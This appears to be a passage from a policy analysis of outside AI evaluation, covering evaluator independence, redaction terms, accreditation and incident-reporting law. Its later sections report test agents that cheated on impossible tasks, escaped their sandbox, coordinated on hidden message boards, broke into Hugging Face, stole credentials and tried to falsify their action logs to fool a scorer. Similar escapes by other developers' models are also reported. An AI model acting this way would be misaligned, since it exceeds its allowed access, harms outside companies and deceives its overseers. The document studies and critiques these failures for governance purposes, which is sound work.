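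METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its main measurement was of Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this substantially uncertain.

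Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

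The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have thought the company was further from 2 than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without the private report and data, METR would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

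The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

### Secrets, lawsuits and scarce staff

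Embedded evaluators learn more of a developer's secrets than remote ones, and the developer has less control over which ones they learn. They may overhear a conversation, or an employee may tell them something the employee would never put in writing. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may inspect the other side's source code only on a secured computer, and they leave without a copy.

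Working on site can be safer than working remotely, because thieves can steal the keys that give remote evaluators access. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Such measures protect files better than ideas, since an evaluator who learns why a training method works will remember it. A waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor would help. Senior US bank examiners, for example, may face a one-year ban on paid work for a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's own employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under such a restriction may be less of a risk than an employee. This argument is persuasive for each individual, but every evaluator still adds to the number of people who know the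 secret.

Written findings also create legal risks. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an embedded evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. The parties can agree that evaluators will warn the developer of any legal demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but they can't agree to ignore a court order.

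Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass a company would give the public little assurance. This is a good answer to a developer that wants public trust, but it is less likely to convince one that is content without it.

Staff time seems a weaker objection. The developer has to vet the evaluators, give them equipment, supervise them and answer their questions, but most of this resembles what a company does for any new employee. METR's study at Anthropic took the evaluators about 28 person-weeks. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and was very costly, so an assessment that prevented even one such incident would probably pay for itself. Its results could also help a developer meet other duties, such as the regular reports on internal use that California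 requires.

The shortage of evaluators is more serious, and Charnock and colleagues concede that the burden falls more heavily on evaluators than on developers. Few organisations can do this work, and the same people also test models before release. If five developers each hosted a team of six, they would need thirty full-time evaluators, and more if the teams rotated. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, so there is little time to spare in testing before release.

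METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more. Between September and early November, METR published its study of Anthropic's research, a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, and the stress test at OpenAI, so embedded work has not yet visibly reduced its other testing. But training experts takes longer than raising money, and continuous assessments at several companies would require far more experts.

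SE Gyges (2026) objects on more basic grounds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The point about authority is correct, and better contracts would only partly solve the problem, because a company can decline to renew them. Evaluators without authority have still achieved some things, including a repair within 24 hours and a published disagreement about a risk threshold. But neither required Anthropic to delay or cancel a model, which is where a lack of authority would matter most.

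## Keeping evaluators independent and competent

A developer that can end an evaluator's contract has influence over the evaluator even if it never threatens to do so. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue the work over time. By this standard, freedom to publish isn't enough if someone else can withdraw the evaluator's access to models.

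Adan and colleagues analysed twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by government AI institutes. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled only the design had partial independence at most. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The finding follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes secure access to resources. Even so, it applies to most private evaluators of frontier models, who design their own tests but run them on the developer's terms.

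### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI selected four organisations for its first embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI must also approve each employee Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

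Goodfire is the least clearly independent of the four. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026) says looks a lot like contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the prospect of such an offer is a conflict of interest that rules about fees would not cover.

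Making audits compulsory doesn't by itself change who chooses the auditor. The Illinois audit law will apply from 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the developer will still be the auditor's client.

A regulator could assign evaluators instead. It would pick one for each assessment from a list of qualified organisations, by lot or in rotation, and the developer could object only on specific grounds such as a conflict of interest. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them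 from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Frontier AI would be a harder case, because few organisations can evaluate the models and no test is as simple as measuring chimney emissions. Choosing by lottery among four or five evaluators would change little at first, but it would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator after a critical report.

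### Who pays

OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The company said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on the results. This rule prevents a developer from paying for a particular finding, but an evaluator may still want to please the developer in the hope of winning another contract.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet it pays its evaluator Accenture, which also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than any other customer does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the partnership, saying that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet.

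Other evaluators decline payment from the developers they evaluate. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as UK AISI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce takes no fee for its work at OpenAI. Both still depend on in-kind support from companies, since OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and several developers have given METR free use of their models.

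Evaluators funded by donations also tend to stay small. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. It has since raised far more, but still much less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. If that gap remains, developers will fund the largest evaluation teams.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for all frontier companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the first members and provide the initial money. Evaluators would depend less on any one company's goodwill. But all the contributors would share an interest in mild assessments, so someone else would have to decide who gets the money. A compulsory levy that a public body collects and distributes would avoid this problem, though it would need a law.

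### Who grants access

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs access to their models. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It let companies withdraw without public notice and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its conclusions. These choices are understandable, but readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

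OpenAI's November pilot gives evaluators much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

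Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She noted that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

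Evaluators had anticipated such disputes. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute AVERI, published an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

- The same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor has.
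- Unhindered access to the company's board.
- Freedom to publish the results.
- Protection from coercion and retaliation.
- Evaluators with different perspectives and specialities at each company.

The Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Evaluators need enough access, time and computing power, and control over what they examine, how they test it and how they present the results. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

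OpenAI's pilot meets some of the letter's conditions, since its four evaluators have different specialities and Transluce can take concerns directly to a board committee. The pilot clearly fails the condition on access. The Forum can't compel a company to do better, but if all its members refused to work below a certain standard, developers could no longer pick the most accommodating among them, though a firm outside the Forum could still accept worse terms.

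### Who edits the report

In late 2025, OpenAI's contracts required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. The excerpts OpenAI released also classed an evaluator's own results as confidential. But in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

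Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Another person said that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information the company considers crucial intellectual property.

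OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October the terms Anthropic was discussing with some evaluators seemed to have changed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose that it has made large cuts.

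A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified (Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The table compares these terms with others that companies and evaluators have published.

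| Agreement | The company's power over the report | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, late 2025 | Written approval before publication | Not specified in the published excerpts |
| METR and four companies, early 2026 | Redaction of the company's non-public information; silent withdrawal | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Redaction in preset categories, no veto | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified |
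| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Requests for redaction; no results on unreleased models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions; which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The later terms are an improvement, but two of the remaining restrictions are serious. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models where inside access is most valuable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. This right lets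 evaluators tell readers that evidence is missing, but readers still can't judge that evidence.

A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face hack after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from the redactions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Evaluators could reveal such influence by publishing the company's comments, minus any secrets, alongside the report. SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement next to the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

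Evaluators can limit who knows a developer's secrets, which protects them without giving the developer control over the text. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR gives each unreleased model a code name, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers directly involved in an evaluation can see the model's output. The policy also tells staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also mean some of the best-informed people outside the companies can say little about them informally.

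Unredacted reports should also go to someone who can act on them. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over redactions. It is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organisation under assessment, so a public body would be a more convincing recipient.

### Where staff work next, and whom they know

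Evaluators who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. A cooling-off period like the one for senior US bank examiners would reduce this conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. However, cooling-off periods may lead some of the field's few specialists to join a developer straight away and never become evaluators.

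People also move from AI companies to evaluators. An Anthropic employee left for METR in September 2026, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports both cases as part of a broader complaint that leading evaluators belong to the same circle as the companies they check. Critics point especially to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. Some White House officials and AI executives share the concern about close ties.

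METR's own disclosures support part of the complaint. SE Gyges points out that METR has said some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants.

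METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to evaluate models. This explains the ties, but they could still affect an evaluator's judgement. They don't guarantee a favourable report, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a risk threshold. Some of the criticism comes from within the community. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the community's flagship project ended up helping AI companies.

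Individual evaluators with close personal ties could step aside. Shared assumptions are harder to address, because a whole organisation can overlook the same danger without anyone having a conflict of interest. The Forum's demand for evaluators with different perspectives may therefore do more good than stricter rules on friendships.

### Accreditation and the AI Office's criteria

Under accreditation, a public body checks evaluators' competence and independence before they can do certain work, and can later withdraw its approval. Soder and Oueslati recommended in 2025 that the EU's AI Office run such a scheme. The Office has since begun developing a scoring system for outside evaluators of models with systemic risk, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026.

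The European Commission's AI Office published its report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, in October. The Office says that evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and the skills to test for it, and must be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

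Scores can show differences that a pass-or-fail decision would miss. A large consulting firm might score well on staff and badly on financial independence, and a small nonprofit the reverse. But a single total could let an evaluator make up for a serious conflict of interest with technical skill, so the Office would do better to require a minimum score on each criterion.

Strict criteria could also reduce outside evaluation. If the Office disqualified most of today's evaluators, more developers could use the Code of Practice's exemption for those that can't find a qualified evaluator. The Office could raise the requirements in stages, or accept an evaluator with a known conflict of interest if a second organisation reviews its work.

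No scheme can certify that evaluators use the right method if researchers haven't agreed on one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is still the case for loss of control. Companies don't make standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants the evidence to be public so that others can examine the reasoning. For now, accreditation can establish that evaluators are skilled and have few conflicts of interest, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting their conclusions about loss of control.

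### What financial auditing can teach

Soder and Oueslati cite the accounting scandals at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as reasons not to rely on a company's own checks. But both companies had outside auditors, so the scandals are at least as much a warning about auditors whom the company chooses and pays.

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban firms. The act also requires a committee of the client's board of directors, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. It bars auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, and a member of the audit team generally can't move straight into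 one of the client's top financial jobs.

A similar board for AI could review a selection of evaluations instead of assessing every model. It could read the unredacted evidence and repeat a few of the tests. Evaluators would know that someone other than the developer might check their work, and the public would have to take less on trust when a report is heavily redacted.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI developers, and could revoke those licences. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding body. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

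Credit ratings show how competition among private checkers can go wrong. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Failure First's *Evaluation monoculture risk* (2026) points to the EU's response, Regulation 462/2013, which requires agencies to disclose conflicts of interest and, for certain complex securities, requires issuers to change agencies periodically.

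AI evaluators face the same basic conflict as auditors and credit rating agencies, because the client has private information, often pays the checker, and benefits from a good result. But auditors check accounts against detailed standards, which AI evaluators mostly lack. A large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing access to one is a serious setback for an evaluator. A bad credit rating comes to light when the borrower defaults, whereas a poor evaluation may go unnoticed for years if the harm it should have warned of is rare. Rules about fees don't protect the independence of evaluators that take no payment but depend on the developer for access. A legal right to access would matter more for them.

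### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers can test public models without an invitation, which avoids most conflicts of interest because the developer neither chooses nor pays them. But they may lose their accounts or face legal threats if their tests break a company's terms of use. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers therefore don't report flaws, or report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several.

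A safe harbour would prevent a developer from suing researchers who act in good faith or closing their accounts, as long as they followed certain conditions. The developer, or a law, would set these conditions, such as leaving users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models after release and follow such rules.

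A safe harbour promised by a company is weaker than one set in law, because the company can withdraw its promise and can't bind prosecutors or other firms. Neither kind would give researchers access to unreleased models or internal systems, so a safe harbour can't replace embedded assessments. But it would let people outside the small group of established evaluators look for problems they have missed.

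## Detecting, reporting and investigating incidents

Evaluators and auditors try to find problems before any harm occurs. When they miss one, somebody has to notice the harm, report it and find out why it happened. The process usually starts when monitoring software or an employee alerts a manager who has the authority to stop the problem. The developer then sends a public body a first report, followed by updates. Outsiders may investigate, and the findings should reach others who could make the same mistake. A break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested almost all of these steps.

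### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The company ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by its released products. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, was responsible for most of the attack.

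Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on an internal server and get onto the internet. An OpenAI team sees some of this. |
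| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. After an alert, staff on duty trace the activity to ExploitGym but see no need to stop the test. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Staff discover the takeover, shut the server down and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 8–9 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off. |
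| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took passwords and keys for several internal services, and copied private data and four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, which never took effect. OpenAI said in an update to its first statement that the agents had used leaked passwords to enter four accounts on other services. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI shut down the prototype's whole model family and stopped training the prototype on 25 July.

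### Detection and escalation inside OpenAI

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, which led them to connect the agents to the break-in.

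The earlier alerts had worked, but the response to them was inadequate. In June the staff on duty knew that agents were using the server as a message board and let the test continue. In July their colleagues found that agents had taken over the server. These colleagues fixed the flaw and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

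OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' chain of thought to more of its research. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because an incident is easier to catch when its course is already known. The rule on pausing probably matters more, since it is meant to keep a test from continuing while staff are still unsure.

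### What the reporting rules require

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
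|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident", of four kinds | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
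| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publicity | No duty to publish the report | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the office |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; the Code binds only signatories | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

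California's law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
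- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The EU's definition is broader but vaguer. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act defines many of its terms loosely or not at all. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines, which give its signatories more certainty. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to trace an incident to its model gets more time to report it.

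The rules also differ in how much a developer must report. Under the Code, the first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Such a report would have left most questions about the July incident unanswered. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raises several of them, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether earlier incidents had given warning, and how long OpenAI took to respond.

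### Whether OpenAI had to report the July incident

The deadlines below assume that OpenAI's time started on 20 July, when it found that its models were involved.

| Rule | Was a report due? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act alone | Probably | No fixed date |
| Code of Practice | Yes, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force | 23 July, had it applied |

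OpenAI has signed the whole Code, which names cyberattacks as an example of a serious breach. The main doubt under EU law is whether the Act covers internal tests, because its duties for models with systemic risk apply once a model is on the market, and the prototype never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and its agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

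Goyal and colleagues state that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena are more cautious, saying it "arguably" did not. The first three kinds of reportable incident clearly don't apply, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out. Goyal and colleagues summarise it as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to measure hacking.

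Evidence of deception has also grown since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Investigators have since found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could still dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The incident would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because this break-in is far removed from mass injury or damage. Goyal and colleagues' conclusion is therefore probably right, but it depends on the developer's own prior judgement.

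The answer would have been the same under the RAISE Act, had it been in force, because it uses California's definition, as does Illinois's SB 315. A shared definition makes compliance easier for developers, but it also means that an incident that falls outside one state's law falls outside all three. Arnold and Llerena object that under these laws a developer has to report an incident only if it already knows how dangerous the incident was, even though reports are supposed to help establish that.

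### How the EU learned of the incident

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July incident from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高 (2026)) reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials, however, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before going public (Foo (2026)). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so if the officials are right, it told the Commission within about a day.

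Both accounts may be partly true, because the AI Office can know something that members of the Parliament don't. The officials described a briefing and said more information would follow. An early briefing is useful, but it doesn't replace a formal report, which has set contents and obliges the company to send updates.

### Incidents disclosed after July

On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during its cybersecurity tests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that Meta had also had a hacking incident involving its models. At both companies, mistakes in setting up the tests had let models reach the internet. Including OpenAI, three developers had failed to contain models in security tests, so it is hard to treat OpenAI's case as a freak accident.

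Another OpenAI incident exposed a different gap in the rules. In the spring, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and passed messages to one another there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI still filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived.

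OpenAI did not file a formal report on a further incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had no formal report. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and in September the company promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. A company framework could fill the gap sooner than a new law, but the company would again decide which incidents to disclose.

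The AI Office's follow-up on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic is the first real test of the EU rules. The office was looking into the incidents by mid-October, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

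Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the only outside investigation of how the agents behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance:

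1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Almost all the evidence the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The questions in scope would help a researcher understand the agents, but a regulator would also want to know why people at OpenAI let the tests continue.

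The investigators first received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was too incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader one on their last visit, for a total of about 1,300. To check how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could use the same method when a developer chooses the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with.

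Wijk and colleagues had no access to the prototype, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access too. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the prototype under slightly different conditions to find out what had caused its behaviour. They also had far more material than they could read, with many transcripts millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and that others probably remain.

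OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It also limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

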